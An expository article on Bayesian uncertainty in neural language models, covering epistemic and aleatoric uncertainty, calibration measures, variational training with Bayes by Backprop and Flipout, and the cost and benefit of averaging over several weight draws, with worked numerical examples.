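# Bayesian uncertainty in neural language models: what sampling the weights costs and what it gains in calibration

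## What does it mean for a language model to be uncertain about its own weights?

A Bayesian language model is a neural language model that keeps a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary model keeps one fixed value for each weight. The spread of the distribution shows how uncertain the weights remain given the training data. MacKay and Neal developed this treatment of neural networks in the 1990s, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026). Using the distribution takes more computation because each random draw is a complete set of weights, and the network has to run again for every draw. Researchers hope the extra computation will produce probabilities that people can trust as stated.

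### From one set of weights to a distribution

A language model takes a text, the context x, and gives each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of being the next token y. A token may be a whole word or a fragment, but we call both "words" here. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and a little on "a", "home" and thousands of other words. To generate text, a program picks a word from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

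A language model computes probabilities p(y | x, θ), where θ is the full set of its weights. Ordinary training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to raise the probability of the words that come next in the training text D. The result is a point estimate, a single value for each weight, which the model uses for all later predictions.

Other settings would have fitted D almost as well, and they can give quite different predictions in contexts that D covers thinly. The Bayesian approach keeps them all in play. It starts from a prior p(θ), a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data, and multiplies it by the probability that each setting gives to the training text. After rescaling so that the total is one, the result is the posterior p(θ | D). A prediction then averages over it:

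p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The predicted probability of the word y is an average over all settings of the weights, with each setting's prediction weighted by its posterior probability. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) shows that ordinary prediction is a special case of the same formula. If all the posterior probability is at the point estimate, the integral reduces to the output of one network.

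Nobody can evaluate this integral exactly for a network of useful size. The weights enter through many nonlinear layers, so no closed formula exists, and there are far too many of them for numerical integration. Practical methods learn an approximate posterior, a simpler distribution that is easy to draw from, and replace the integral with a model average over S Monte Carlo samples θ₁, …, θ_S:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) · Σₛ p(y | x, θₛ)

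The random error of this average shrinks as 1/√S, so halving it takes four times as many draws. More draws do not reduce the error caused by the mismatch between the approximate posterior and the exact one.

### Two sources of uncertainty

After "She opened the", the next word could be "door", "letter" or "window". This is aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even with the right weights and more training text, because text can continue in several ways. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right weights. It is large where the training text has few relevant examples, and more data can reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg note that with unlimited data, the posterior concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes.

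Entropy puts numbers on both. The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the possible words. It is zero when one word has all the probability and largest when every word is equally likely; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The standard decomposition is an identity of information theory:

H( average prediction ) = average of H( each prediction ) + I( y ; θ )

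The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the model average. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which measures how uncertain the next word would still be, on average, if we knew the weights. This counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the mutual information between the next word and the weights, which counts as epistemic uncertainty. It is never negative, because the entropy of an average of distributions is at least as large as the average of their entropies.

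If a posterior has only two equally likely settings of the weights, and one gives a particular word probability 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5, the model average is 0.7. With all other words grouped as a single alternative, the entropy of that average is 0.611 nats. The entropies of the separate predictions are 0.325 and 0.693, so the expected entropy is 0.509 and the mutual information, which is the epistemic part, is the remaining 0.102. If both settings instead give the word 0.7, the average and the total entropy are unchanged, but all of the uncertainty is aleatoric and the mutual information is zero. Because the averaged probabilities are identical in the two cases, measuring the epistemic part requires separate predictions from more than one draw of the weights. With a point estimate the epistemic part is zero by construction, as *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and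 Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) points out for its own baseline, however little data the model was trained on.

The 0.102 nats is also the average amount by which learning the right setting of the weights would reduce the entropy of the prediction. Learning that the first setting is right would lower the entropy to 0.325, while learning that the second is right would raise it to 0.693, so better knowledge of the weights can leave a prediction less certain. Observing whether the word comes next would likewise reduce uncertainty about the weights by 0.102 nats on average. If the word does come next, Bayes' rule moves the probability of the first setting from 0.5 to 0.64; if it does not, to 0.17. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) uses this symmetry to choose training examples. Its method requests labels where the average prediction is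 uncertain but the individual settings are confident, because there they disagree most. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) computes the quantity at every word of a generated text, using several LoRA adapters (small pairs of matrices trained on top of a frozen model) as the draws.

Gillis and Trappenberg call this decomposition a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as aleatoric under one class of models and epistemic under another. A model that sees only the previous word, for example, has to treat as chance what a longer context would explain. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) also criticises mutual information as a measure of ignorance, partly because it does not reach its maximum when ignorance is complete. With two possible outcomes, a posterior spread evenly over every probability from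 0 to 1 gives a mutual information of only 0.193 nats. A posterior split evenly between "certainly this word" and "certainly not" gives 0.693, although it rules out every probability except 0 and 1. The same paper cites evidence that estimates of epistemic uncertainty become almost useless once aleatoric uncertainty is substantial. This is a problem for language models, because several continuations are nearly always reasonable.

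### Checking probabilities against outcomes

Entropy is calculated from a model's own distributions, without comparing them with real text. Predictions averaged over the posterior would match real frequencies if the prior and the model were right and the integral were exact. In practice none of these conditions holds, so researchers measure the match directly.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this for the top prediction, so about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A stricter version covers the whole distribution, so words given a probability of 20% should come next 20% of the time.

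The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin m by its number of predictions nₘ:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, which fall into two confidence bins. The upper bin has 60 predictions with mean confidence 0.90, and 48 of them are correct, an accuracy of 0.80. The lower bin has 40 with mean confidence 0.60, and 22 of them are correct, an accuracy of 0.55. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins, by an average of eight percentage points across the predictions.

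An accuracy measured on 40 predictions has a standard error of about 0.08, so chance alone could produce the gap in the lower bin. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE above zero on a finite test. Errors inside a bin can also cancel, so the gap may vanish if half the predictions are overconfident and half are underconfident. The ECE therefore depends on the choice of bins, and values from two papers are comparable only if both bin predictions the same way. For language, the top-word version also ignores how the model divides the rest of its probability among thousands of other words.

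Two other measures score each prediction against the word that occurred. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p(y | x) over the true next words. A true word given probability 0.7 has a loss of 0.357 nats, one given probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and the loss has no upper limit. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) relates perplexity to the number of plausible next words. A model that spread its probability evenly over 20 words, always including the right one, would have perplexity 20. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for the word that occurred and 0 for all others. It never exceeds 2, so one confident error cannot dominate the average as it can with NLL.

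NLL and the Brier score are strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution minimises them in expectation. ECE is not strictly proper, and a model can have zero ECE but still predict poorly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard example of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each word at its overall frequency in the language. This model is useless for writing a sentence but fully calibrated, because each word turns up as often as the model predicts. For example, it gives "the" a probability of a few per cent everywhere, and "the" does turn up that often.

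### Why perplexity and calibration can part ways

This example uses the same numbers as before, but now the weights are fixed and the numbers describe two equally common kinds of context. A certain word comes next 90% of the time in one kind and 50% of the time in the other. Three models predict whether the word will come next.

| Probability given in the two contexts | NLL (nats) | Perplexity | Brier score | ECE |
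|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.611 | 1.84 | 0.420 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.522 | 1.69 | 0.345 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 (the true frequencies) | 0.509 | 1.66 | 0.340 | 0 |

The constant model in the top row is perfectly calibrated but has the worst perplexity. The model in the middle row distinguishes the contexts but overstates the word's probability by five percentage points in each. It has better perplexity and a better Brier score than the constant model, but worse ECE.

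*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains the pattern by splitting the loss into two parts. Calibration error is the part that an ideal relabelling of the model's outputs could remove, for instance by reading every 0.95 as 0.90. Refinement error is the rest, and it arises because the model fails to separate cases that differ. The overconfident model's loss of 0.522 nats consists of 0.013 calibration error and 0.509 refinement error, while the constant model's 0.611 is all refinement error. ECE measures only miscalibration. Perplexity reflects both parts, and refinement error is often much the larger, so better perplexity from a posterior is not enough to show better calibration.

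Real training produces the same divergence. Berta and colleagues tracked both errors while training an image classifier and found that they reach their minima at different times, so stopping at the lowest loss is best for neither. Guo and colleagues had seen something related in a 110-layer image network, whose NLL on test images got worse late in training while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network picked the right class more often but assigned poorer probabilities. Berta and colleagues note that language models pretrained in a single pass over a huge corpus are often well calibrated, but fine-tuning, which typically repeats a small dataset several times, tends to undo this.

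The constant model's excess loss over the ideal one is 0.102 nats, which equals the mutual information in the two-setting example because the calculation is the same, with the kind of context in place of the weights. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* proves the general version and calls this loss epistemic. For a calibrated model, all the loss that a better model could remove is information about the next word that is in the context but that the model does not use. Sampling weights from a posterior may not reveal this loss, because disagreement between draws reflects only the errors they do not share. If every draw ignores the context in the same way, the measured epistemic uncertainty is zero.

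### From the next word to the whole answer

People mostly want to know whether an answer is right, and next-word probabilities do not measure that directly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of the first word is split among phrasings that mean the same thing, so a low value may reflect only a choice of wording. The problem disappears when the whole answer is one token, as in a multiple-choice question.

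To measure confidence in the meaning of an answer, Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.7, and a well-calibrated model's leading answer is right on 70% of the questions with that confidence. All 50 answers come from the same weights, unlike in Monte Carlo sampling of the weights. In more than 650 evaluations, on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated in this sense when they answered directly. The explanation is that training should already have removed miscalibration that is easy to correct. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, for example, shifting some probability away from its leading answers would lower the training loss. This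 argument requires the model to predict its own distribution of answers before the first word. It fails when the model reasons step by step, and the measured calibration on mathematics problems also broke down in that case.

Calibration also fails when later training optimises something other than the probability of text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in a pair over the rejected one, was markedly miscalibrated, while the version fine-tuned only on example answers was better calibrated. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), which tested 20 models on scientific questions, found that after instruction tuning, next-word probabilities were largely uninformative but agreement between repeated answers was still reliable. This finding is more favourable to tuned models than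 that of Nakkiran and colleagues, and the disagreement is unresolved. In the later study, the largest differences were between models from different companies. Grouping answers by meaning can also introduce errors, since it usually relies on another language model to judge which answers mean the same.

Another gap appears when the model generates long text. In training, it always continues real text, but in use it continues its own output, so small errors feed back into the context. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text, while the exponential of the entropy per word, the corresponding figure for its own long generations, rose to 61.2. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the comparison on models of up to about 70 billion parameters and found that, on ordinary prose, the larger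 models drifted nearly as much as the smaller ones. Instruction tuning lowers the entropy of the generated text but worsens the NLL on human text.

Under a distribution over weights, multiplying the average probabilities of individual words can give the wrong probability for a phrase, because the same unknown weights govern every word. Suppose two settings of the weights are equally likely, and each word in a two-word phrase has probability 0.9 under one setting and 0.5 under the other. Each word's average probability is 0.7, and multiplying these averages gives 0.49. But the phrase has probability 0.81 under the first setting and 0.25 under the second, so its actual probability under the posterior is 0.53. Multiplying the word-by-word averages is equivalent to drawing new weights for each word, and the error can grow with the length of the answer.

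## How is a distribution over millions of weights learned, and why is one sample per step enough?

Bayes' rule gives the posterior in one line:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

The numerator is easy to compute for any single setting of the weights, but the rescaling factor p(D) is hard to compute because it is the average of p(D | θ) over every setting the prior allows. Trying just ten values for each of 100 weights would require computing p(D | θ) 10¹⁰⁰ times, and language models have millions or billions of weights. Random search does not help much, because good settings are rare and scattered. Renumbering the hidden units in a layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so every good setting has a huge number of equally good copies elsewhere.

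Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation problem, searching a family of simple distributions q(θ) for the member closest to the posterior. The standard algorithm for neural networks is Bayes by Backprop, from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015). Langevin sampling, dropout and the Laplace approximation are other ways to approximate the posterior.

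### The variational bound

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(θ) − log p(θ)], where E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence from q to the posterior is

KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)) = E_q[ log q(θ) − log p(θ | D) ]

This still contains the unknown posterior. But by Bayes' rule, log p(θ | D) equals log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) − log p(D). Substituting this and rearranging gives

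log p(D) = E_q[ log p(D | θ) ] − KL(q ‖ p(θ)) + KL(q ‖ p(θ | D))

The left side does not depend on q. The last term is unknown but never negative, so the other two terms on the right add up to at most log p(D). Their sum is the variational lower bound, also called the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

L(q) = E_q[ log p(D | θ) ] − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

Because the total is fixed, raising the bound by one nat brings q one nat closer to the posterior. Training can therefore move q toward the posterior without computing p(D).

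The first term, the expected log-likelihood, is high when weights drawn from q predict the training text well. Maximizing it alone would put all of q on the single best-fitting setting of the weights, which amounts to ordinary training. The second term penalizes q for moving away from the prior, which keeps q from collapsing to a point.

### Independent Gaussians and the reparameterisation

The usual choice for q is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a million weights, this requires two million numbers, while a Gaussian that also described how each pair of weights varies together would require about 500 billion.

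If the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight, the KL penalty has a closed form:

KL(q ‖ p) = ½ · Σⱼ ( σⱼ² + μⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ² )

The μ² term pulls the means towards zero, as weight decay does in ordinary training. The −log σ² term grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so no weight's σ can reach zero.

The expected log-likelihood has no such formula, because the weights act through the whole network. It has to be estimated from random draws, and this creates a difficulty for gradient-based training. A number from a random generator has no derivative with respect to μ or σ. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, solved this by separating the randomness from the parameters:

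θ = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1

The result has the same distribution as before. But for a given ε, θ is an ordinary function of μ and σ, with derivative 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, gives the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weight θ. By the chain rule, the gradient is then g for the mean μ and g · ε for the standard deviation σ.

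### One step of Bayes by Backprop

Consider a weight with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 and the standard Gaussian prior. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw ε = 1.2 and set θ = 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.62. Every other weight gets its own ε.
2. Run the network with the drawn weights on a minibatch, a small random part of the training data, and backpropagate. Suppose that the loss gradient for this weight is 2.
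3. Compute the gradients of the KL penalty. They are μ = 0.5 for the mean and σ − 1/σ = −9.9 for the standard deviation. Multiplied by a KL weight of 1/1000, they become 0.0005 and −0.0099.
4. Add the two parts. The gradient is 2 + 0.0005 = 2.0005 for μ and 2 × 1.2 − 0.0099 ≈ 2.390 for σ.
5. Move both numbers against their gradients. With a learning rate of 0.01, μ falls to 0.480 and σ to 0.076. The next step starts with a new ε.

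Step 2 is the same calculation as in ordinary training. As Blundell and colleagues stress, backpropagation supplies the gradient for θ, and the algorithm only has to scale and shift it.

The KL weight is needed because the bound includes the penalty once for the whole training set, while each step uses only one minibatch. If an epoch (a full pass through the data) has 1,000 minibatches, each should carry a thousandth of the penalty. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives about the same figure for a Transformer trained on minibatches of 128 from 100,000 examples. Without the weight, the gradient for σ in the example would be 2.4 − 9.9 = −7.5, and the step would widen the distribution instead of narrowing it. The shares need not be equal. Blundell and colleagues had good results when the first minibatch of an epoch carried about half of the penalty, the second a quarter,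 and so on, so that the data outweighed the penalty later in the epoch.

A larger learning rate could have made σ negative, which a standard deviation cannot be. Blundell and colleagues therefore train an unrestricted number ρ and set σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), which is always positive.

### Why one draw per step is enough

A gradient from one draw of the weights is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible draws is the exact gradient of the bound. More draws per step would reduce only the noise, which training can instead average out over many steps.

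Sampling noise affects the gradient for σ much more than the gradient for μ. Suppose the loss in the example is quadratic in the weight, with a gradient that rises by 0.099 for each unit of θ. The gradient at the mean is then 1.988, and a typical draw shifts it by about 0.01, so one draw is enough for μ. The gradient for σ changes sign with ε. The draw of 1.2 gave 2.390, but a draw of −1.2 would have given −2.381. Over all draws, the loss part averages 0.099 × 0.1 = 0.0099, which cancels the KL part. The average gradient for σ is zero, so σ was already at its best value and the 2.390 was all noise.

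The cancellation also shows that the standard deviation σ settles where σ² = w / (h + w), where h is the curvature (0.099 here) and w is the KL weight. σ becomes small for weights that strongly affect the loss and stays close to the prior's standard deviation for weights that barely affect it.

When the learning rate is small, q barely changes over a thousand steps, so the sum of the gradients from those steps is close to a thousand times the exact gradient. The relative noise in the sum is smaller than in a single step's gradient by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. Taking ten draws per step would also reduce noise, but it would require ten times as many passes through the network. Ten steps with one draw each require the same computation as one step with ten draws, but they use ten minibatches instead of one and update the weights ten times.

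Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) point out in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* that training converges in theory to a local optimum if the step size shrinks suitably and there are enough steps, but that this can take unreasonably long if the noise is too large.

### The noise that larger minibatches do not remove

Kingma and Welling reported that one sample per example was enough with minibatches of about 100. Each example had its own random variables, so a minibatch of 100 contained 100 separate draws. But when the weights are random, the usual practice is to draw them once for the whole minibatch, because drawing separate weights for each example would be far too slow. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals, 2017) does this for recurrent language models.

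All examples in the minibatch then share the same accident. If the draw happens to make one weight too large, it distorts all their gradients together, and averaging over examples cannot remove the distortion. For M examples, the variance of the averaged gradient is

variance = v / M + c · (M − 1) / M

Here v is the variance for one example and c is the covariance that the shared draw causes between two examples. If v = 100 and c = 0.2, the variance at 100 examples is 1.2, only slightly more than the 1.0 that separate draws would give. At 8,192 examples, it is 0.21, whereas separate draws would give 0.012. Beyond a certain size, enlarging the minibatch barely reduces the variance.

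Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, found that the benefit of larger minibatches began to level off between 100 and 1,000 examples in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a recurrent language model.

Kingma and colleagues measured the size of the noise in a network that recognises handwritten digits, using minibatches of 1,000. These are the gradient variances for its top layer:

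| Source of weight noise | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 |
| One draw per example | 14,000 | 2,600 |
| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 |
| No weight noise | 2,800 | 59 |

The bottom row contains only the noise from the choice of examples. Late in training, nearly all the noise came from sampling the weights, and separate draws removed less than half of it. Training therefore works with one draw per step, but it is much noisier than ordinary training.

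### Local reparameterisation and Flipout

The local reparameterisation trick, the third row of the table, samples a layer's outputs instead of its weights. Before the nonlinearity, each output is a sum of inputs times weights. Because the weights are independent Gaussians, the output is also Gaussian, with mean Σ aᵢμᵢ and variance Σ aᵢ²σᵢ², where aᵢ is an input and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of its weight. For inputs 1 and 2, weight means 0.5 and −0.2, and weight standard deviations 0.1 and 0.2, the output has mean 0.1 and variance 0.17. The program can sample the output directly from this Gaussian, with fresh noise for each example.

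A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million. In Kingma and colleagues' implementation, an epoch took 7.4 seconds, compared with 1,635 seconds with separate weights for each example. The variance was about half that of separate weights, because one random number's effect on an output is easier to detect than the effects of a thousand.

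The trick is exact only if each example uses each weight once. Recurrent networks and Transformers apply the same matrices at every word. Independent noise at every word would amount to sampling new weights for each word, although the same unknown weights apply to the whole text.

Flipout works with repeated weights too. It draws one set of random deviations from the mean weights for the minibatch, then flips the signs of different deviations for different examples. A Gaussian deviation of +0.12 is as likely as −0.12, so each example still gets a correct draw from q. The signs come from two random vectors, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs, and each weight's sign is the product of the entries for its input and output. A 1,000 × 1,000 layer thus needs 2,000 signs per example. Flipout uses two matrix multiplications, one for the mean weights and one for the deviations, which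 roughly doubles the computation per step.

With Flipout, the examples still share the sizes of the deviations, so they are not fully independent. The remaining covariance was too small to matter in Wen and colleagues' measurements, and the variance kept falling in inverse proportion to minibatch size up to about 8,000. When they trained two small image networks with Bayes by Backprop on minibatches of 8,192, Flipout needed about a third as many steps. Each step took twice as much computation, so training was 1.5 times as fast overall.

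Flipout has less shared noise to remove when minibatches are small. Wen and colleagues also tried it on recurrent language models with minibatches of 32 and 40. They used random weights with a preset spread to prevent overfitting and did not learn a posterior. A character-level model improved only from 1.230 to 1.227 bits per character. A word-level model gained more, and its perplexity fell from 75.7 to 73.2.

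### What the distribution costs

The independent Gaussian doubles the number of trained parameters, and the optimiser's memory grows with it. Adam, the most common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every trained parameter, so Bayes by Backprop stores six numbers per weight, compared with three for an ordinary model. For a billion weights at four bytes per number, that is 24 gigabytes instead of 12, not counting gradients, the drawn weights and the network's intermediate results. The IVON optimiser avoids most of the extra memory by calculating σ from a running average that replaces one of Adam's.

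A training step with a single draw needs one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary training. Each further draw adds another forward and backward pass, plus memory for its intermediate results. In *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026) spread these draws over several GPUs, all using the same minibatch. This reduces the memory each GPU needs, but the usual method of splitting the data between GPUs was still faster for a fixed amount of work.

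Large training runs already split each minibatch across GPUs, so they can use more draws without extra passes. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) draw separate weights on each GPU for its share of the minibatch. On 64 GPUs, one step then averages over 64 draws, and the noise from sharing a draw falls by a factor of 64. They also found that a single draw often gives reasonable results.

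The amount of tuning needed is harder to predict. Suppose a model with 20 million weights trains on a million words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Guessing uniformly gives a loss of log 10,000 = 9.2 nats per word, so even perfect prediction could raise the log-likelihood by only 9.2 million nats. The weight in the worked example has a KL penalty of 1.93 nats. If all 20 million weights had the same penalty, the total would be 38.7 million nats, about four times the largest possible gain in log-likelihood. Maximising such a bound tends to leave many weights close to the prior, and the model underfits.

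The common remedy is to give the penalty less than its correct weight. Kingma and colleagues divided it by three in one variant, which performed better than all the other dropout methods they tested. Dividing by three has the same effect as counting every training example three times, so q is narrower than the data justify. A related remedy, the cold posterior, raises the entire posterior to a power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. This sharpens the prior as well as the influence of the data.

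Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2026) compared four families of priors on three image datasets, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Independent Gaussians clearly performed better at temperatures below 1, while the family of the prior made little difference. They recommend tuning the temperature on validation data before spending much effort on the prior. Blundell and colleagues found that learning the prior during training made results worse. They attribute this to a prior with few parameters adapting quickly to the poor initial weights and then holding the network near them.

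### What independent Gaussians cannot represent

Treating the weights as independent rules out correlations between them, and a single Gaussian cannot cover several separate groups of good settings. Training also minimizes KL(q ‖ p), which is large when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none but can be small even when q misses much of the posterior. The fitted Gaussians therefore tend to be too narrow.

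It is tempting to conclude that the predictions must be overconfident, but correlations can reverse this. Take a linear model with two weights whose inputs are always equal in the training data. The data then determine the sum of the weights but reveal nothing about their difference. With a standard Gaussian prior and enough data to add 50 to the precision (the inverse of the variance) of each weight, the variances are:

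| Quantity | Exact posterior | Independent Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | 0.505 | 0.020 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Difference of the weights | 2.00 | 0.039 |

The independent Gaussians make the variance of each weight about 26 times too small. But predictions on inputs like the training data depend on the sum of the weights, and the variance of that sum is twice as large as it should be. In the exact posterior, a higher value of one weight is offset by a lower value of the other, and independent draws lose this compensation. With 100 equal inputs instead of two, the variance of the sum would be 98 times as large as it should be.

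Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that this is general in Bayesian linear regression with a prior that treats all directions alike. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field predictive variance is never smaller than the exact posterior's. This offers one explanation for the benefit of cold posteriors. In the example, a temperature of about 0.5 would correct the variance of the sum but further shrink the variance of the difference, which is already far too small, so a single temperature cannot correct the variance for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The proof covers only linear models, so its relevance to a Transformer is a plausible analogy.

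A good posterior should be less certain in the gap between two clusters of training data. For nonlinear networks, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a network with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights often cannot represent this extra uncertainty. On certain lines between two points, the variance of the output never exceeds the sum of the variances at the ends, so if the variance is low at both clusters, it must also be low in the gap. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that served as a reference for the exact posterior, did show the extra uncertainty.

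Foong and colleagues also proved that the strict limit disappears with two hidden layers, where suitable independent Gaussians can come arbitrarily close to any continuous pattern of means and variances. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, go further and argue that deep networks do not need correlated weights, because several layers of independent weights can produce similar predictions to a shallower network with correlated ones. Researchers still dispute whether maximising the bound finds these good solutions. In Foong and colleagues' experiments it often did not, even in deeper networks. However, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, on a small artificial dataset, a network with three hidden layers was clearly less certain in the gap, though its uncertainty rose less than under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

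Some correlations between weights are practical to model. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) analyses a family of distributions in which each neuron's input weights may be correlated, while different neurons stay independent. A neuron with 1,000 inputs still needs about 500,000 covariance numbers. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) instead writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and puts the independent Gaussians on their entries. Weights computed from a shared entry are then correlated. At rank 16, a 1,000 × 1,000 layer needs 64,000 trained numbers instead of two million, but every matrix drawn from the posterior has rank at most 16.

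## What is lost by predicting with one set of weights, and what do more samples cost?

One draw of the weights per training step is enough because the errors of separate draws average out over thousands of steps. No later steps correct a prediction, so the choice of weights matters more. Posterior-mean prediction sets every weight to its mean μ and runs the network once. Single-draw prediction also runs it once, with weights μ + σε for one random ε. A model average over K draws takes K runs. As K grows, this average approaches the full average over the approximate posterior, written p̄(y) below.

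### The loss from a single draw

If the next word turns out to be y, the full average has a loss of −log p̄(y). A random draw θ has a loss of −log p(y | θ), which varies from draw to draw. On average over draws, the single draw loses this much more:

extra loss for y = log p̄(y) − E_q[ log p(y | θ) ]

Jensen's inequality guarantees that the difference is never negative. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This holds for each word, and so for any text, even if the posterior is badly wrong. A single draw can still give a particular word a higher probability than the average does.

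The typical size of the loss depends on which words occur. If they follow the averaged prediction, we can weight each word by p̄(y) and sum:

Σ p̄(y) · E_q[ log p̄(y) − log p(y | θ) ] = E_q[ KL( p̄ ‖ p(· | θ) ) ]

The extra loss is then the expected KL divergence from the average to a single draw. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, call this the reverse mutual information, because ordinary mutual information is the expected divergence in the opposite direction.

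In the earlier example, two equally likely settings give a word probability 0.9 and 0.5, with an average of 0.7. The divergence from the average is 0.154 nats for the first setting and 0.082 for the second, so a random draw loses 0.118 nats on average. This multiplies perplexity by e^0.118, or about 1.125. If the settings disagreed this much at every word, a model with perplexity 20 under the full average would have 22.5 with single draws. Three quarters of the loss comes from cases where the word does not occur. The average loss in those cases is 0.294 nats, compared with 0.043 when the word occurs, because one setting gives all other words a combined probability of only 0.1.

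The variational bound uses the loss of single draws, not the loss of their averaged prediction, so training rewards settings that predict well alone and only penalizes disagreement between them. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, argues that this is the wrong target when no setting of the weights matches the true distribution. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the best single setting, although an average of several different ones might predict better. Masegosa's alternative objective adds a variance term, derived from a tighter version of Jensen's inequality, that rewards disagreement. In the two-setting example, this term guarantees that the average beats a single draw by at least 0.041 nats, and the actual margin is 0.118 nats.

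### How quickly more draws help

Averaging K independent draws divides the variance of the predicted probability by K. A second-order expansion of the logarithm then gives the remaining loss:

extra loss for y ≈ Var[ p(y | θ) ] / ( 2K · p̄(y)² )

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, prove that the error of this approximation shrinks as 1/K², provided that the probabilities stay above some positive minimum. For the two-setting example, weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives 0.095/K. The exact values are close to that:

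| Draws K | Extra loss (nats) | Estimate 0.095/K | Perplexity factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.095 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.048 | 1.061 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 1.028 |
| 8 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 1.013 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few draws of the weights. Going from one draw to two reduces the loss by 0.059 nats, while going from four to eight reduces it by only 0.014 and requires four more runs of the network.

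The loss in the formula depends on the spread of the probability relative to its mean, so it can be large for rare words. Suppose one setting of the weights gives a word probability 0.01 and the other gives it 0.001. The absolute difference is tiny, but if the word occurs, a single draw loses 0.55 nats on average compared with the mean of the two.

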